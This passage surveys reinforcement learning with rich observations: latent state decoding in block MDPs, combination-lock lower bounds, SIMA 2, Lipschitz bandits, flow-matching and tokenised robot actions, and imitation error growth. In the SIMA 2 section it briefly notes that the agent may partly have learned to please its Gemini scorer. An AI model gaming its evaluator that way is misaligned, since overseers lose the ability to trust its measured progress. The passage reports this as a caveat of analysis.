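Du and colleagues use the agent's actions as training labels. Suppose the robot starts at the front door. The action "left" takes it to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and to the hall with probability 0.1, and "right" reverses these probabilities. The robot tries both actions equally often and trains a function to predict from each new image which action it just took.

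The best prediction for any picture of the kitchen is "left" with probability 0.9 and "right" with probability 0.1. For any picture of the hall, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Two pictures of the kitchen may share no pixel values, but they get the same prediction. The agent can therefore sort its pictures by prediction into two clusters, which are the two latent states.

It then estimates how its actions lead from cluster to cluster and works out a policy for reaching each one. To learn the states at the next step, it goes to every known state, tries all the actions there, and predicts from each new image the pair of state and action that came before. If it samples these pairs with probabilities $\nu(s,a)$, Bayes' rule gives the best prediction for an image of state $s'$:

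$$b_\nu(s,a\mid s')\;\propto\;\nu(s,a)\,p(s'\mid s,a),$$

scaled so that the values for all pairs add up to 1.

Du and colleagues prove that least-squares regression finds these probabilities if it has enough data and the right function is among the candidates.

The clusters are easy to separate if these predictions differ a lot between states. The sum of the absolute differences is $0.8+0.8=1.6$ for the kitchen and the hall. In a deterministic environment, the sum is always 2, the maximum, because each pair of state and action leads to only one state.

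It can also be 0. Suppose the robot comes to a crossing where the light is red or green with equal probability, whatever the robot did before. The colour gives no information about the previous action, so the algorithm puts both colours in one cluster, even though they are easy to tell apart and the right action depends on them. Du and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur.

An earlier method by Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, doesn't need to exclude them, because it tests candidate value functions instead of clustering images. If policy $\pi$ brings the agent to a certain step, the average error of candidate $g$ in the Bellman equation at that step is

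$$\sum_s P^\pi(s)\,\delta_g(s),$$

where $P^\pi(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and $\delta_g(s)$ is the candidate's average error there. With $M$ possible states, both factors are lists of $M$ numbers. The errors under at most $M$ suitably chosen policies therefore determine the errors under all others, however many images there are. The disadvantage is the computation. According to Du and colleagues, algorithms of this type are either intractable or cumbersome in practice.

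### How much experience is enough?

Suppose that the interaction consists of episodes of $H$ steps, that there are $K$ actions and at most $M$ latent states at each step, and that transitions are deterministic. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of candidate functions for the regression. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes that Du and colleagues need for an ε-optimal policy is

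$$M^2K^2H\,\ln|\mathcal{G}|\;+\;\frac{MKH^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The left term comes from finding the states, and the right term from measuring their rewards. The bound for random transitions has higher powers of $M$ and $K$. It also grows if some state is hard to reach or if the predictions for two states are similar.

The number of images doesn't appear in the formula. For three states per step, four actions, 20 steps, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $2^{100}$ candidates, the formula gives about 0.2 million episodes for the states and 9.6 million for the rewards. Squaring the number of candidates adds only another 0.2 million episodes.

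But the number of images can still matter through the size of $\mathcal{G}$. If there are $N$ images and the agent considers every way of assigning them to $M$ states, it has $M^N$ candidate decoders, and $\ln M^N=N\ln M$. For a billion images and three states, this is about 1.1 billion. So the agent benefits from the block structure only if it can rule out most assignments in advance without ruling out the correct one, for example by considering only neural networks of a certain size.

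The hard environments in a proof from *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, have only three latent states per step but $2^{H+2}$ images, where $H$ is the number of steps. That is more than four million images for 20 steps, and each possible decoder divides them among the states differently. *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* (2022) studies how fast an agent can learn a decoder when it has no set of candidate decoders to start from. Such an agent can't tell which state a new image belongs to, so it needs images that recur.

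### Combination locks

Without the block structure, learning can take exponentially long even if there are only a few distinct images. For example, suppose a lock has four buttons and opens only after the right sequence of 20 presses. There are $4^{20}$ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion. If the agent sees the same image after every press, it can only try one sequence after another. At one attempt per second, trying them all would take about 35,000 years.

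If the picture instead shows whether all the presses so far were correct, the agent needs at most three failed attempts per step, or 60 in total. The lock has the same latent states in both cases, but the picture reveals them only in the second.

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) prove this formally in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*. For every learning algorithm, there is a deterministic environment with only $2H$ latent states in which the algorithm needs on the order of $K^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to find an ε-optimal policy with probability above 2/3. We would expect the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ if the lock gave its reward at random, say with probability 0.6 for the right combination and 0.5 for every other. The agent would then have to try each combination about 100 times to notice the difference.

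Giving the agent a list of candidate policies doesn't help either, even if the logarithm of the list's length is small. The environments in the proof come with $K^H$ candidates, and for the lock the logarithm of this number is only about 28. The theorem rules out any bound that is polynomial in this logarithm, the number of states and the number of steps.

### Testing the decoder on a lock

Du and colleagues tested their algorithm on a somewhat easier lock. Each step has two good states and one bad state, and an agent that enters the bad state can never return to a good one. In a good state, two of the four buttons lead to good states at the next step, and the other two lead to the bad state. The agent can receive a reward only at the last step, where pressing a correct button in a good state gives a reward half the time.

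In one version the transitions are deterministic. In the other, a correct button leads to the less likely of the two good states with probability 0.1. The correct buttons differ from state to state, so in this version the agent has to look at the image to know which button to press.

Each image is a list of numbers, of which three indicate the state and the remaining $H$ are coin tosses. With $H = 50$ steps, each state has $2^{50}$ possible images. A second kind of image has Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every number, so images of different states overlap and the block assumption fails.

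Two comparison algorithms received the latent state directly. Each algorithm had 100,000 episodes, and a lock counted as solved once the average reward reached half the maximum. The results are medians over 25 runs.

| Algorithm | What it sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with random exploration | latent state | fails on locks of 15 or more steps |
| Q-learning with planned exploration | latent state | episodes needed grow about linearly with the number of steps |
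| Decoder, linear functions | state plus coin tosses | the same growth, with about five times as many episodes |
| Decoder, linear functions | noise with $\sigma=0.3$ | fails on 40 steps with random transitions |
| Decoder, small neural network | noise with $\sigma=0.3$ | fails on 30 steps, with or without random transitions |

Random exploration fails because it stays on a rewarding path through all 15 steps of the lock in only about one of every 33,000 episodes. In a longer run, it took 170,000 episodes to solve the lock. The decoder did better even though it had to learn from the images, which shows that its advantage comes from how it explores.

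The failures at high noise are understandable too. At $\sigma=0.3$, even the best possible single-image decoder misreads about 1.7% of images, so it makes at least one mistake in about half of all 40-step episodes. At $\sigma=0.2$, where the algorithm still worked well, the best such decoder makes a mistake in fewer than 2% of episodes.

The experiment provides less evidence about vision, because three numbers in every image encode the state almost directly and a linear function can extract it. Recognising a kitchen from any angle and in any light requires a much richer class of functions, which raises $\ln|\mathcal{G}|$ and makes the regression harder to compute.

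### When one image isn't enough

A photograph of a rolling ball shows where the ball is but not how fast it is moving. Two successive photographs show both. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) places the block model in a wider family of environments, in which the last $L$ percepts and the actions between them determine the latent state. The block model is the case $L=1$, and the rolling ball is an example of $L=2$.

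The number of attempts an agent needs depends on how long it has to act without seeing the result. Suppose the lock with 20 steps shows after every fifth press whether the agent is still on the right path. The agent then has four stages with $4^5=1{,}024$ combinations each, so it needs at most 4,096 attempts, which is many more than 60 but far fewer than a trillion.

For some environments, no $L$ is large enough. One example is the hidden bit with the unreliable sensor, which had infinitely many predictive states. No $L$ is enough there because every finite series of readings leaves some doubt about the bit.

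Even if every image reveals the state, learning to decode the images can take too much computation. The device described earlier, which encrypts every percept with a 256-bit key, leaves $2^{256}$ candidate decoders. Since $\ln|\mathcal{G}|$ is only about 177, the bound on the number of episodes is modest, but the agent must break the cipher to find the right decoder. Du and colleagues assume that the agent has a subroutine for least-squares regression, and no fast one is likely to exist in this case.

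According to *To Distill or Decide?*, learning in block models is typically intractable because it includes supervised learning problems that are already intractable. It can be strictly harder than the matching regression problem, where the learner only has to predict a label from an image. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) therefore compares it with two regression problems, one predicting from a single image and the other from a pair. The paper also considers an agent that can reset the environment to any image already seen, which is possible in many simulators but not in a real kitchen.

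A simulator can also show the agent the latent state during training. *To Distill or Decide?* reports that this provably reduces the computation needed for learning in block models. The trained agent can still work from images alone, but this approach requires a simulator that resembles the environment.

### A television in the background

Suppose every room in the robot's building has a television. If each television shows a new, unrelated picture in every cycle, the block model can treat the picture as part of the random variation between images of the same room. The robot's actions don't affect the picture, so with enough data the best prediction of the last action doesn't depend on it.

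A film is harder, because each scene depends on the one before. The block model requires images to be independent given the latent states, so the state has to include the scene, even though the robot doesn't need that information. With ten rooms and 1,000 scenes, there are 10,000 latent states instead of ten, and the term $M^2K^2H\ln|\mathcal{G}|$ grows by a factor of a million.

Bisimulation, a coarser notion of similarity, avoids this. It treats two states as one if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities, so it would merge all scenes of the film. Du and colleagues acknowledge that bisimulation is more general than their model, but object that the few methods for learning such an abstraction with guarantees on the amount of data needed could handle only a small number of candidates.

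Irrelevant detail can also mislead exploration. Some agents look for situations where their predictions fail, assuming there is something to learn there. If such an agent finds a remote control that selects a random channel, it may keep pressing the button forever, because it can never predict the next picture. Du and colleagues point out more generally that this kind of exploration can't cope with random transitions.

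A result from March 2026 reduces the film's effect on learning but does not eliminate it. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) divides the state into a part that the agent's actions influence and an exogenous part that changes independently of them. The paper bounds the regret, the reward an agent loses while it is still learning. Only the number of exogenous states appears in the leading terms of the bound, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this dependence.

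The saving is plausible because the agent sees how the exogenous part changes in every cycle, whichever action it takes. Similarly, the agent in the Two Coins Game learns from every toss what all three guesses would have earned. A table for the film alone needs 1,000 rows, compared with $10{,}000\times4=40{,}000$ for an ordinary table of the building.

Exogenous parts of a percept can still be relevant. The weather is exogenous, for example, but an agent that sells umbrellas should watch it. Maran and colleagues' bound therefore grows with the number of scenes, even if the film never affects a reward. To ignore the film completely, the agent must also learn that it is irrelevant.

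### Asking questions about the history

Hutter's own proposal, from 2009, was to compare different ways of summarising the history. Let $\phi$ be a function that maps every history to a state. Two histories are alike if $\phi$ maps them to the same state, and the best $\phi$ is the one with the lowest cost

$$CL(s_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})+CL(r_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n},a_{1:n})+CL(\phi),$$

where $CL$ stands for code length, the number of bits needed to describe the states, the rewards and the function $\phi$ itself.

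*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) uses a version of this criterion to extend MC-AIXI. The trees in MC-AIXI branch on the most recent bits of the history. The new agent's trees can branch on any yes-or-no question about the history, such as "Has the infection rate risen since the last cycle?", and the list of answers is the agent's state.

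One of their small tests shows what this adds. The agent bets or passes in each cycle, and a bet usually wins if the cycle number is a multiple of a number on a secret list. The observation is always the same, so a better camera would not help. The agent needs to check whether the cycle number is a multiple of 2, 3 and so on.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues drop the code length of the states from the objective they minimize, because it has no direct connection to reward. A film in the background then adds nothing to this objective, since questions about it don't help to predict rewards. To choose questions, their program draws 500 random sets of eight questions, checks which questions in each set help to identify situations where a particular reward is likely, and keeps those that pass in at least 90% of the sets they appear in.

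The main test is an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 contacts, taken from email records. In each cycle every person tests positive, tests negative or remains untested, so there are $3^{1133}$ possible observations, about $10^{540}$. People are ranked by how central they are in the network and split into fifths. The agent has 11 actions. It can do nothing, vaccinate one fifth, or quarantine everyone from the top of the ranking down to the end of any fifth. Positive tests and interventions reduce the reward, and ending the epidemic adds 2 per person.

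Yang-Zhao and colleagues supplied 1,489 questions. The table shows how many the program kept in two experiments, one with a weak vaccine and one with a strong one.

| Subject of the question | Supplied | Kept, weak vaccine | Kept, strong vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| observed infection rate | 55 | 8 | 3 |
| change in the infection rate | 80 | 7 | 9 |
| how often the agent took an action recently | 693 | 17 | 9 |
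| exact sequence of the latest actions | 633 | 2 | 2 |
| trend of the rewards | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| infection rate estimated by simulation | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,489 | 34 | 23 |

With the weak vaccine, the agent learned to quarantine people almost all the time, which ended the epidemic quickly. With the strong vaccine, it mostly vaccinated and only occasionally quarantined. Two older methods that received the same 1,489 questions didn't improve. The agent also failed to improve when a random forest, a standard selection method, chose 30 questions for it, so the choice of questions matters.

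The learned behaviour was still not optimal, except possibly with the weak vaccine. With the strong vaccine, the agent never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice has no further effect. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the 1,489 questions didn't contain enough information to show this. The agent selects a similarity relation only from material that people have prepared.

The selection rule also selects questions only by whether they help predict the next reward. In a combination lock, every reward before the last step is 0, so questions about the early steps would not help predict it. The rule could therefore discard the questions that show whether the agent is on the right path. The decoder of Du and colleagues distinguishes states on the right path from states off it because different actions lead to them.

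### SIMA 2: from pixels to keys

Current systems handle far richer percepts than those in any of these tests. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games. It receives colour frames at 720p and instructions in ordinary language, but has no access to the game's internal state. The agent writes text, and a fixed program turns it into commands for 96 keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements in discrete steps. The possible actions and percepts are therefore finite in number, but there are too many to store in a table.

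The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. The SIMA Team trained it further on recordings of people playing, paired with written instructions, and on a smaller set of examples to which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. The team then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks whose outcome a program could check.

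In games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and almost as often as human players. Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts, so general knowledge of images and text was evidently not enough to control a game.

These results don't show that an agent can learn such games from raw percepts alone. Before SIMA 2 saw its first frame, it could recognise a campfire or a tree in many styles, and human players had shown it which keys to press. In the block model, this prior training greatly narrows the choice of decoders. The experiments don't measure how much experience an agent would need without this training, and SIMA 1 isn't a suitable comparison because it also started with a pretrained vision system.

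The tests in unfamiliar games are more informative about similarity. In Minecraft, which was not part of the game training, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. However, Gemini had probably learned a lot about Minecraft from the internet. ASKA is a stricter test because it only came out in 2024, and SIMA 2 did clearly better than SIMA 1 there too. People who were new to these games succeeded on their first attempt in about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks, but the SIMA Team warns against comparing people and agents directly, because they fail for different reasons.

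SIMA 2 also learned from its own experience in the game ASKA. A Gemini model scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter, and eventually on all of them. Because the same kind of model provided both the training signal and the final scores, the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that kind of model scores highly. But a separate test also supports real progress. After practising on tasks set by another Gemini model, the agent followed human instructions through the early stages of the game and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than it had before.

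The agent's memory remains a weakness. A single frame doesn't show what is behind the player or inside a closed chest, so the agent has to remember earlier frames. But it also has to respond quickly, so the SIMA Team limits how much of the history it can see. If two histories differ only in what happened before the earliest frame it still has, the agent can't tell them apart, even when they require different actions.

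## What changes when actions are continuous?

SIMA 2 moves its mouse in discrete steps, but a robot's motor accepts any voltage within a range. A best action still exists if the range is compact and the value of an action never drops suddenly at the limit of a sequence of actions. But the agent has to find that action, and it can try only finitely many.

An agent with continuous actions can't find the best one by trial and error if the actions' rewards are unrelated. Suppose a dial can point to any number between 0 and 1. One number, drawn uniformly at random, earns a reward of 1, and every other number earns 0. Until the agent hits the winning number, it sees only zeros, so its choices can't depend on where that number is. Any sequence of choices, even an infinite one, therefore has probability 0 of hitting it. If the dial had only 1,000 positions, the agent could find the winning one in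 at most 1,000 attempts by trying each position once.

### Nearby actions with nearby rewards

The usual remedy is to assume that a small change in the action changes the expected reward only slightly. The expected reward $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,|x-y|$ for all actions $x$ and $y$. With $L=1$, turning the dial by 0.01 changes the expected reward by at most 0.01. A repeated choice without states is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, and adding this assumption makes it a Lipschitz bandit.

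The simplest method is a grid. The agent picks the $K$ points $1/K, 2/K,\dots,1$ and treats them as unrelated actions. Over $T$ trials it loses reward in two ways:

- The best action may lie between two grid points. It is within $1/K$ of one of them, so for $L=1$ the grid costs at most $T/K$.
- Rewards are noisy, and it takes about $1/\Delta^2$ trials to tell apart two actions whose expected rewards differ by $\Delta$. With $T/K$ trials per action, the agent can detect differences of about $\sqrt{K/T}$. It may settle for an action that is worse by this much, which costs about $T\sqrt{K/T}=\sqrt{KT}$.

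For a million trials, this gives:

| Grid points | Cost of the grid | Cost of exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

The losses are about equal at $K=T^{1/3}=100$, where each is on the order of 10,000, or 0.01 per trial. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) credits this method to a 2004 paper by Robert Kleinberg.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which matter here. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) gives an explicit bound of $12\,T^{2/3}\sqrt{\ln T}$ for this case, which is about 446,000 for a million trials. The agent could lose almost half of the highest possible total and still be within this bound.

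With $d$ dials, a grid with $m$ points per dial has $m^d$ points, so the two costs are about $T/m$ and $\sqrt{m^dT}$. They balance at $m=T^{1/(d+2)}$, and the total loss is of order

$$T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}.$$

*Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) cites a lower bound showing that no algorithm can improve on this exponent in the worst case. To see why, suppose an agent controls one dial, and every setting earns 0.5 on average except in one of 100 short intervals, where the expected reward rises to 0.505 in the middle. Detecting such a small rise takes about 40,000 trials in one interval, so checking all 100 takes about 4 million. An agent with a million trials will often miss the right interval and earn 0.005 less per trial than it could have, or 5,000 less in total.

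### Grids that adapt

The agent can do better if good actions are rare and lie close together. The zooming algorithm starts with a coarse grid and adds points only where the rewards look high. The exponent in its regret bound is $(d_z+1)/(d_z+2)$, where the zooming dimension $d_z$ measures how quickly the number of near-best grid points grows as the grid gets finer.

If the reward has a sharp peak, $1-|x-x^*|$, the actions whose reward is within $r$ of the best fill an interval of length $2r$. A few pieces of length $r$ cover it at any scale, so $d_z=0$ and the loss over a million trials is on the order of 1,000. For the flatter peak $1-(x-x^*)^2$, the interval has length $2\sqrt r$ and needs about $2/\sqrt r$ pieces, so $d_z=1/2$ and the loss is on the order of 4,000. In the worst case $d_z=d$, and the adaptive grid gives no improvement.

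Adaptive methods don't always perform better in practice. In simulations in *Lipschitz Bandits* (2014), an algorithm that used a plain grid and ignored how close actions were to each other beat some adaptive algorithms because their uncertainty estimates were too cautious.

*Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) weakens the goal instead of adding assumptions. It compares the agent with the best policy that spreads each action evenly over a distance $h$ on either side. If the reward is Lipschitz with constant $L$, spreading an action lowers its expected reward by at most $Lh$. If the reward isn't Lipschitz, a single high-reward action adds nothing to the expected reward of a spread-out action, so the agent no longer has to find it.

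The same work covers agents that see a percept before each choice. For $L=1$ and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the loss is of order $T^{2/3}(\ln|\Pi|)^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $2^{100}$ candidates and a million trials, this expression is about 41,000, regardless of the number of percepts.

### Seven joints

A grid is impractical for a robot arm. Seven joints with 256 levels each give $256^7=2^{56}$ commands, about $7\times10^{16}$. Trying each command once, at 50 per second, would take 46 million years. Learning at the Lipschitz rate is also impractical, because an agent needs about $100^{d+2}$ trials to bring the average loss down to 0.01 per trial, which is a million trials for one joint and $10^{18}$ for seven.

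Majeed and Hutter point out that their binary coding also works approximately for continuous actions. The arm would then need 56 binary decisions per command, but a full search of the possible commands would be no shorter.

### Policies that output a few numbers

A policy can compute the parameters of a distribution instead of a separate probability for each action. For a robot with seven joints, a neural network can output a mean and a standard deviation for each joint, which takes 14 numbers instead of $2^{56}$ probabilities. The robot then draws each joint's command from the corresponding Gaussian.

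The agent can improve such a policy without searching over actions. If it draws action $a$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and receives reward $R$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}\Big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over trials, so the agent can estimate the slope from experience and move the mean uphill. Ronald Williams published this kind of estimate in 1992.

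Suppose the reward is $1-(a-0.7)^2$, a formula the agent doesn't know, and the agent's policy has $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.1$. If it tries the actions 0.6 and 0.4, it receives rewards of 0.99 and 0.91. The two estimates of the slope are 9.9 and −9.1, and their average is 0.4, which is the true slope. Each estimate alone is far off. Subtracting a typical reward from $R$ makes the estimates much less noisy without changing their expectation. If the agent subtracts 0.95, both estimates become 0.4.

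With seven joints, the same trials provide estimates for all seven means at once. But the agent only climbs toward the nearest peak. If there is a higher but narrow peak at 0.1, four standard deviations away, the agent will almost never try an action there.

In 2014, David Silver and colleagues described a related method that needs no random actions to compute the slope. The agent learns a smooth estimate of how good each action is and changes its policy in the direction that raises this estimate.

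### Turning noise into an action

A Gaussian has only one peak. Suppose a robot must drive round a pillar, and half the drivers in the demonstrations steer left (−1) while half steer right (+1). A policy that minimises its average squared error steers straight ahead (0) and hits the pillar.

Generative policies can represent both choices. They start from random noise and change it step by step into an action. In flow matching, as *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses it for robot models with up to 552 billion parameters, training mixes a demonstrated action $A$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

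$$A^\tau=(1-\tau)\,\epsilon+\tau A,\qquad 0\le\tau\le1.$$

As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to the action, with velocity $A-\epsilon$. A network $v_\theta$ learns to predict this velocity from the mixture, $\tau$ and the percept by minimising $\|v_\theta-(A-\epsilon)\|^2$. To choose an action, the robot draws new noise and moves it along the predicted velocity. *ScaleVLA* does this in four steps.

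For the pillar we can calculate the best possible prediction. At position $x$ and flow time $\tau$, the average demonstrated action is $\tanh\!\big(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\big)$, and the velocity is this average minus $x$, divided by $1-\tau$. If the noise happens to be 0.5, four steps give:

| $\tau$ | Position | Average action, given the position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
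| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.17 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | | |

The robot steers right, but with noise of −0.5 it would steer left. The network still predicts an average of demonstrations, but the position gradually determines which ones are included. Four steps aren't always enough, since with noise of 0.1 they end at 0.80.

It is less clear whether this ability explains the success of generative policies. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 28 common benchmarks and rejected several popular explanations of why they beat plain regression. A much simpler two-step policy did as well as flow matching.

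### Actions as tokens

Many robot models are vision-language-action models, which start from a language model that also reads images. Such a model already outputs tokens, so the simplest way to control a robot is to turn the robot's commands into tokens too. The common scheme divides the range of each joint into 256 bins and uses one token per joint at each time step. Two arms with 14 joints in total, controlled 50 times per second, need 700 tokens for one second of movement.

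Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, found that this works badly for fast, precise tasks. At 50 commands per second, each command is almost the same as the last. A model can therefore get a low training error by repeating the previous token, and it learns little about the movement.

Their tokeniser first compresses the movement, much as JPEG compresses images. It takes one second of commands, rescales each joint's values to roughly −1 to 1, and applies the discrete cosine transform, which expresses a curve as a sum of slow and fast waves. It then multiplies the coefficients of these waves by 10 and rounds them to whole numbers.

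For example, the transform turns the four commands 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 into the coefficients 1.00, −0.45, 0.00 and −0.03, which the tokeniser rounds to 10, −4, 0 and 0. Decoding gives 0.24, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.76. Smooth movements leave mostly zeros, and byte-pair encoding, which language models use to merge frequent letter sequences, packs these into few tokens. The tokens for the slow waves come first, so the model produces the overall shape of the movement before its details.

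| Data set | Joints or other dimensions | Commands per second | Tokens per second, bins | Tokens per second, FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

In most cases, FAST needs about 30 tokens per second for each robot arm, regardless of how often the robot receives commands. The model learned to clear a table and fold shirts with FAST, but made no progress on either task with bins.

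### Tokens or flow matching?

Pertsch and colleagues also compared FAST with flow matching, using the same robot model, π0, and the same data. After training on about 10,000 hours of robot data, the two versions performed equally well, but their costs differed:

| | FAST tokens | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Relative training time (GPU hours) | 1 | 5 |
| Time to generate one second of movement | about 750 ms | about 100 ms |
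| Steps per second of movement | 30 to 60 tokens | 10 |
| Parameters used in each step | 2 billion | 300 million |

With equal training time, the FAST version did clearly better. Most of the researchers work at Physical Intelligence, which developed π0, so they had no obvious reason to make the flow-matching version look bad.

Later tokenisers learn the code with a neural network. *ActionCodec* (2026) reports a success rate of 89.5% after 5,000 training steps, compared with 38.6% for FAST. But Jawaid, Swerdlow and Xiang (2026) got a different ranking in *NAT* when they trained one policy per method on four simulated benchmarks together. They trained their own tokeniser on data that excluded the test robots. The table shows success rates in percent.

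| Method | LIBERO-Long | Meta-World | RoboMimic | RoboCasa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | 74.4 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 47.0 |
| FAST | 68.6 | 39.4 | 35.1 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| ActionCodec | 61.8 | 32.2 | 39.1 | 30.5 | 40.9 |
| OAT (learned tokens) | 70.3 | 9.2 | 40.0 | 26.8 | 36.6 |
| Diffusion Policy (no tokens) | 57.5 | 31.8 | 29.2 | 25.2 | 35.9 |
| NAC (learned tokens) | 57.2 | 7.9 | 26.1 | 25.0 | 29.0 |

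NAT's lead over FAST is small, and on Meta-World FAST is slightly ahead. NAT also lets the robot start moving sooner, because it describes 32 commands for seven joints with 14 tokens and the robot can start after the first four. In larger models, NAT matches a flow-matching version on some benchmarks and produces its first actions sooner. A version of NAT trained only on human hand movements did almost as well as one trained on all the data.

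*Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 learned tokenisers and found that those with large errors always led to poor policies, but that among the precise ones, precision did little to predict success. In one group, the less precise tokenisers tended to do better. Chen and colleagues explain that a policy often produces token sequences that never occurred in the demonstrations. Because tokens are only labels, a sequence with one wrong token may decode to a very different movement. They trained tokenisers to recover the right movement even from altered tokens and to make the tokens easier to predict. Together these changes raised success by about 11 percentage points in simulation and by 37 on real robots.

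Some systems use both methods. According to *Physical AI* (2026), π0.5 first learns to predict FAST tokens and only later adds a small flow-matching network that produces the commands. Training on tokens is faster, and early errors from a new flow-matching network can damage what the language model has already learned. It is still unclear how best to combine the two methods.

### Why small imitation errors can grow

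These robot models mostly learn from demonstrations rather than rewards. In behaviour cloning, the learner fits a policy to an expert's recorded actions. A small mistake takes the learner slightly off the expert's path, where it has no recordings to copy and may make a larger mistake.

With discrete actions, the loss from this problem is bounded. Suppose the learner picks exactly the expert's action with probability $1-\delta$ in each of $H$ steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner makes at least one mistake with probability at most $H\delta$, and then loses at most $H$, so its expected loss is at most $H^2\delta$. For $H=50$ and $\delta=0.0001$, this is 0.25 out of a possible 50. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) cites a stronger result by Foster and colleagues (2024). If a deterministic expert's policy is one of $|\Pi|$ candidates and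 the learner sees $n$ demonstrations, the loss is at most of order $H\ln|\Pi|/n$.

This argument fails for continuous actions, because the learner almost never hits the expert's action exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the loss can grow exponentially with $H$. In their setting, the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action. The learner doesn't know this function and can't practise or query the expert. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, meaning the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially.

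The core of the proof is a pair of systems that look the same in the demonstrations. With one choice of their parameter, the state consists of two numbers $p$ and $q$, the action of two numbers $u$ and $v$, and the systems are:

| | Next $p$ | Next $q$ | Expert's $u$ | Expert's $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | $1.4p+0.6q+u$ | $-0.6p+0.2q+v$ | $-1.4p-0.6q$ | $0.6p$ |
| System 2 | $-0.9p+0.6q+u$ | $0.2q+v$ | $0.9p-0.6q$ | $0$ |

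Both experts bring $p$ to 0 in one step and keep it there. If the demonstrations start with $p=0$, they have $u=-0.6q$ and $v=0$ in both systems, so the learner can't tell the systems apart. It still has to choose a response to nonzero $p$. Suppose it adds $a\,p$ to $u$. Each step then multiplies an error in $p$ by $1.4+a$ in system 1 and by $a-0.9$ in system 2. Choosing $a=-1.4$ removes the error in one step in system 1 but multiplies it by −2.3 per step in system 2. The best compromise, $a=-0.25$, gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in size after 50 steps. Setting $u$ and $v$ to 0 would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

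In the full construction, some demonstrations start in another region, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve. The learner can fit this curve only up to some error $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows, and this error pushes $p$ away from 0. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that any learner that returns a simple policy has, in some system of this family, an expected loss of at least

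$$C\,\min\{1.05^H\epsilon_n,\;c\},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $H$ or $n$, and $c$ depends only on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result holds however the learner uses the demonstrations, and even if it knows the rewards.

A policy is simple in this sense if its average action is a smooth function of the current state, it has no memory, and any noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. A Gaussian with fixed standard deviations qualifies. It matters just as much that the learner doesn't know which system it is in, since a learner that knew it was in system 1 would choose $a=-1.4$.

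If the system is unstable without control, no kind of policy avoids the problem. The factor is then $2^H$ if the state has enough dimensions (37 are enough for 50 steps).

### Which remedies work?

More complicated policies can avoid this problem. In the example, the learner can alternate between $a=-1.4$ and $a=0.9$. One of them is right, so $p$ returns to 0 within two steps, and the error never grows by more than a factor of 2.3. The learner can also choose between them at random at each step. An error then survives $t$ steps with probability $2^{-t}$. It becomes very large in these rare cases, but a bounded loss limits the damage. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such policies succeed on their construction, but not that they work in general.

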